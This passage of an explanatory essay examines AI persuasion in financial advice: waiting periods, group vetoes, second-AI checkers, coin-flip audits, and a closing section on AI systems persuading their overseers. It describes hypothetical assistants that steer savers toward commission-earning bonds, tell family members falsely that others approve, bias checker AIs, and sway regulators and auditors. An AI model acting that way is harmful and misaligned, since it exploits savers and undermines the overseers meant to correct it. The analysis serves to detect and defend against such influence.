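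Companies disagree about whether such frameworks should cover persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, and said it would rely on other measures, such as rules against using its products for political campaigning. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed later that year, calls for such frameworks to cover harmful manipulation. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a model document that the research nonprofit based mainly on a draft of the code, lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code, like the AI Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. That definition is hard to apply in testing before release, when the harmful outcomes haven't happened yet.

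### Waiting, human advice and groups

A waiting period returns the decision to the saver, who makes it later and away from the assistant. In a survey cited by Rahman and colleagues, one in five Americans who had followed financial advice from AI acted immediately, without asking a follow-up question, and nearly a third said the advice had hurt their finances.

Persuasion probably won't wear off during a short wait. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of AI's effect on opinions faded within five to ten months, but at a steady rate only about 4 to 8 percent of it would disappear in the first week. The real figure may be higher, because memories usually fade fastest at the start. Even so, the earlier example, in which half of the unsuitable buyers changed their minds within a week, was probably too optimistic if fading is the only cause. A week's wait is useful mainly because it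 gives the saver time to compare rates and talk to someone. A clever persuader would therefore use the conversation before the wait to make both seem unnecessary.

The independent human adviser that courts look for in undue influence cases can supply missing facts as well as time to think. Suppose an hour of advice costs £200. That is well worth paying when a saver is about to lock up a £20,000 emergency fund, but hardly worth it when the risk is a slightly worse bond that would cost them £250 over five years. The adviser is also only as independent as their sources, so one who prepares by asking the same AI model the saver used would just pass on that model's opinion.

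Involving family or friends is cheaper, but how well it protects the buyer depends on how the group decides. Suppose three people hear the pitch, and each has a 40 percent chance of recognising that the bond is unsuitable. If they decide by majority vote, they reject it only 35 percent of the time, less often than one person deciding alone. Majority voting exaggerates whichever way most people lean, so it helps a persuader who usually succeeds. If any one of the three can veto the purchase, they reject the bond 78 percent of the time. But a veto also blocks good purchases. If each person would wrongly object to a good bond 10 percent of the time, the group would turn down 27 percent of good bonds.

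These figures assume that the three people judge independently. Linch counts changing what people think others believe as a form of persuasion, and an assistant that talks to all three could do this by telling each of them, truthfully or not, that the other two are in favour. It would be safer for only one of them to talk to the assistant. How people get on with each other also matters, because a veto gives little protection if nobody in the family dares to use it. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight of AI depends on relationships among the people around a system, as well as on the relationship between the system and its official overseer.

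### When a second AI helps

A second AI adviser could check all 37 of the assistant's claims in moments, which the saver doesn't have time to do, and list the dozen facts the assistant left out. This would restore some of the saver's own judgement, because they could decide whether each missing fact matters to them. If the second AI only told them not to buy, they would have two systems they can't evaluate, and believing the second one would shift their trust without making them any better able to judge the purchase themselves.

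Moving trust to a second AI can still be worthwhile, as it is for patients who rely on a surgeon. The saver is better off trusting an adviser that earns no commission and that somebody has tested. But the two AIs must also make different mistakes. Suppose the assistant misleads 100 savers, and each of them asks a second AI that catches 90 percent of misleading pitches. Only 10 savers are still misled. If both AIs share a blind spot that covers half of the cases, the second AI misses those 50 and 5 of the other 50, so 55 savers are still misled. Even if it caught every pitch outside the blind spot, 50 would still be misled. A checker from another company, with different training, may therefore be a better choice than the most capable one.

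Telling a very weak checker to be tough or sceptical may not make up for its weakness. The Decoder reports that when AI agents bargained for people in an Anthropic experiment, the instructions people gave their agents hardly mattered. A weak checker may still be good enough for simple tasks such as comparing interest rates.

The assistant may also be able to influence the second AI. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested whether agents analyse the same numbers differently when the description of the subject changes. It found that, in all three subjects, agents reached a positive conclusion most often when the description fitted what they already believed and least often when it went against their beliefs. An assistant could gain from this by describing its bond as prudent to a second AI that favours caution.

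*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) sets up a purer test of such persuasion, in which two AI agents do research in a shared workspace and never talk directly. One can influence the other only by posting findings on a forum, where it chooses what to report and how to present it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor had a similar power over the judge. In the bond example, the second AI could reduce this risk by reading the bond's terms and listing the important facts before it sees the assistant's pitch.

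The second adviser may also be biased. *The Quiet Bundling* examined about 3,600 decisions by coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to see whether they favoured their own makers. The agents did not rate their own company's work more highly when they reviewed code. The paper separately tested how they chose which company's software tools to use, which is closer to recommending a bond. An adviser with a good record of explaining finance may still be biased when it recommends products.

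Savers might also choose a second adviser for the wrong reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) built three AI advisers around each participant's own values. One matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, another only the decision, and the last only the reasons. Participants chose which to consult and which, if any, to let act for them. A saver who keeps an adviser because it once gave the right answer may not notice that its reasons were wrong, and those reasons could lead to a bad answer about the next product.

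### Finding influence with coin flips

A randomised audit can reveal influence that none of the people affected noticed. In Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial, the 50 analysts made four decisions each, or 200 in total. If the agent had no influence, about 100 of these would match its coin flips. The standard deviation, a measure of how far chance usually moves the total, is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. In the trial, 172 decisions matched (86 percent). That is 72 more than expected, or about ten standard deviations, so luck can't plausibly explain it.

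No analyst could have detected the agent's influence alone. Even if the agent had no influence, each analyst would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four coin flips, so about three of the 50 would do so by luck. An analyst who matched all four had made four defensible choices. The pattern appears only when someone who knows how the coins fell adds up everyone's decisions.

The ten-standard-deviation figure assumes that the 200 decisions are independent. People who trust AI may follow it every time, which makes their decisions cluster. Because each decision in this trial had its own coin flip, clustering doesn't weaken the evidence that there was some influence, but it does make the 86 percent a less precise estimate of how strong that influence was. Clustering would matter more if a single coin flip covered all of a person's decisions, as when a company gives each customer one version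 of its assistant. In the worst case, the 200 decisions would provide only as much evidence as 50 independent ones, and the result would be about five standard deviations from chance, which is still very strong evidence.

An auditor could run the same test on savers by having the assistant favour one of two bonds, chosen at random for each saver. If 52 percent bought the bond their version favoured, an audit of about 5,000 savers would detect the influence four times out of five. With a million savers, the auditor could detect a shift of a fraction of a percentage point. Audits are therefore well suited to detecting small losses spread over many people, the harm that courts find hardest to deal with.

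Steering real customers toward bonds at random is acceptable only if the bonds are about equally good. The auditor could instead give a random group a plain comparison table and no assistant, then compare what they bought with what the assistant's users bought. This would measure the assistant's overall effect without steering anyone who wasn't already being steered.

Both audits need the company's cooperation, or a law that compels it, because outsiders can't change a commercial assistant's instructions. Outsiders can open test accounts and record what the assistant recommends. That would show which products it favours, but not how strongly real savers respond to its recommendations.

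An audit also doesn't show whether the influence is bad. If an excellent adviser convinced nearly everyone to buy the better bond, the comparison with the plain table would show a large effect. To judge the influence, auditors would have to compare how the two groups fared, for example in interest earned, penalties paid and complaints made a year later, and someone would have to choose those measures. A persuader could also concentrate on whatever the auditors didn't test. For example, an audit of two bonds would miss an assistant that described the bonds fairly but talked people out of paying off their debts.

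### Persuasion that people want

Limits that weaken harmful persuasion will probably also weaken useful persuasion, including the coaching that many people ask for. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which tailored conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted two months. A cap on message length or a ban on tailoring might have made those conversations less effective.

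The lost benefit could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI coach helps 5 in 100 smokers to quit, and a cap reduces its effect by the same 30 percent as in the political experiments. It would then help only 3.5 in 100, so among a million smokers, 15,000 would keep smoking because of the cap.

Lawmakers could reduce this drawback by making the limits depend on who chose the goal and who profits. A smoker who asks for help to quit has chosen the goal before the coach says anything, and the coach's maker need not earn more from one outcome than another. The saver asked only for a good product, and the assistant chose which one to push based on the company's commission. The law could allow full-strength persuasion towards a goal the user has set, as long as the user can cancel it at any time and the company has no stake in the choice.

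This exception would not cover every useful kind of persuasion, since few people who believe in a conspiracy theory ask an AI to talk them out of it. It would also tempt companies to get users to set goals that suit a later sales pitch, such as "help me to be more prudent" a week before offering them a bond. But without the exception, the limits would treat a coach and a salesperson alike, which seems hard to justify.

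### Persuading the overseers

Inspectors, regulators and company boards are people, and a system that can persuade savers may be able to persuade them too. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with bad aims could influence the people who audit them. Skill may not protect the auditors. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer assistance, in which the six most skilled readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the assistance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of AI also wears down the mental skills that overseers need. They want developers to build in support for critical judgement and organisations to adopt procedures that maintain people's skills.

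Overseers are also more valuable targets than savers. Persuading one saver earns the company one commission, but persuading a regulator to drop a rule could earn it commissions from a million savers. A company could reasonably put far more effort into persuading the regulator.

The overseers most at risk of being persuaded are those who have to talk to the system. An inspector can check whether sales figures were part of a model's training without hearing the model's arguments. So can an auditor who counts matches with a coin toss, since arguments can't change the count.

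Even so, the auditor has to decide which choices to count, which customers to include and how much influence is too much. The 50 analysts mostly followed their agent on judgement calls like these, and an auditor who used the company's own AI to analyse the results would be in the same position. To prevent this, auditors can publish their plan before the audit begins and do the analysis without the system they are auditing. Mitchell and colleagues' concern about fading skills also applies, because an auditor who has relied on AI for years may no longer be able to work without it.

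Another defence is to require approval from several overseers, such as the company's board, an outside tester and a regulator. If they judge independently, a persuader that wins over each of them 80 percent of the time gets past all three only 51 percent of the time. With a 99 percent success rate against each, that rises to 97 percent. Extra overseers help much less against an almost irresistible persuader, and keeping it from talking to them becomes more important than adding more overseers.
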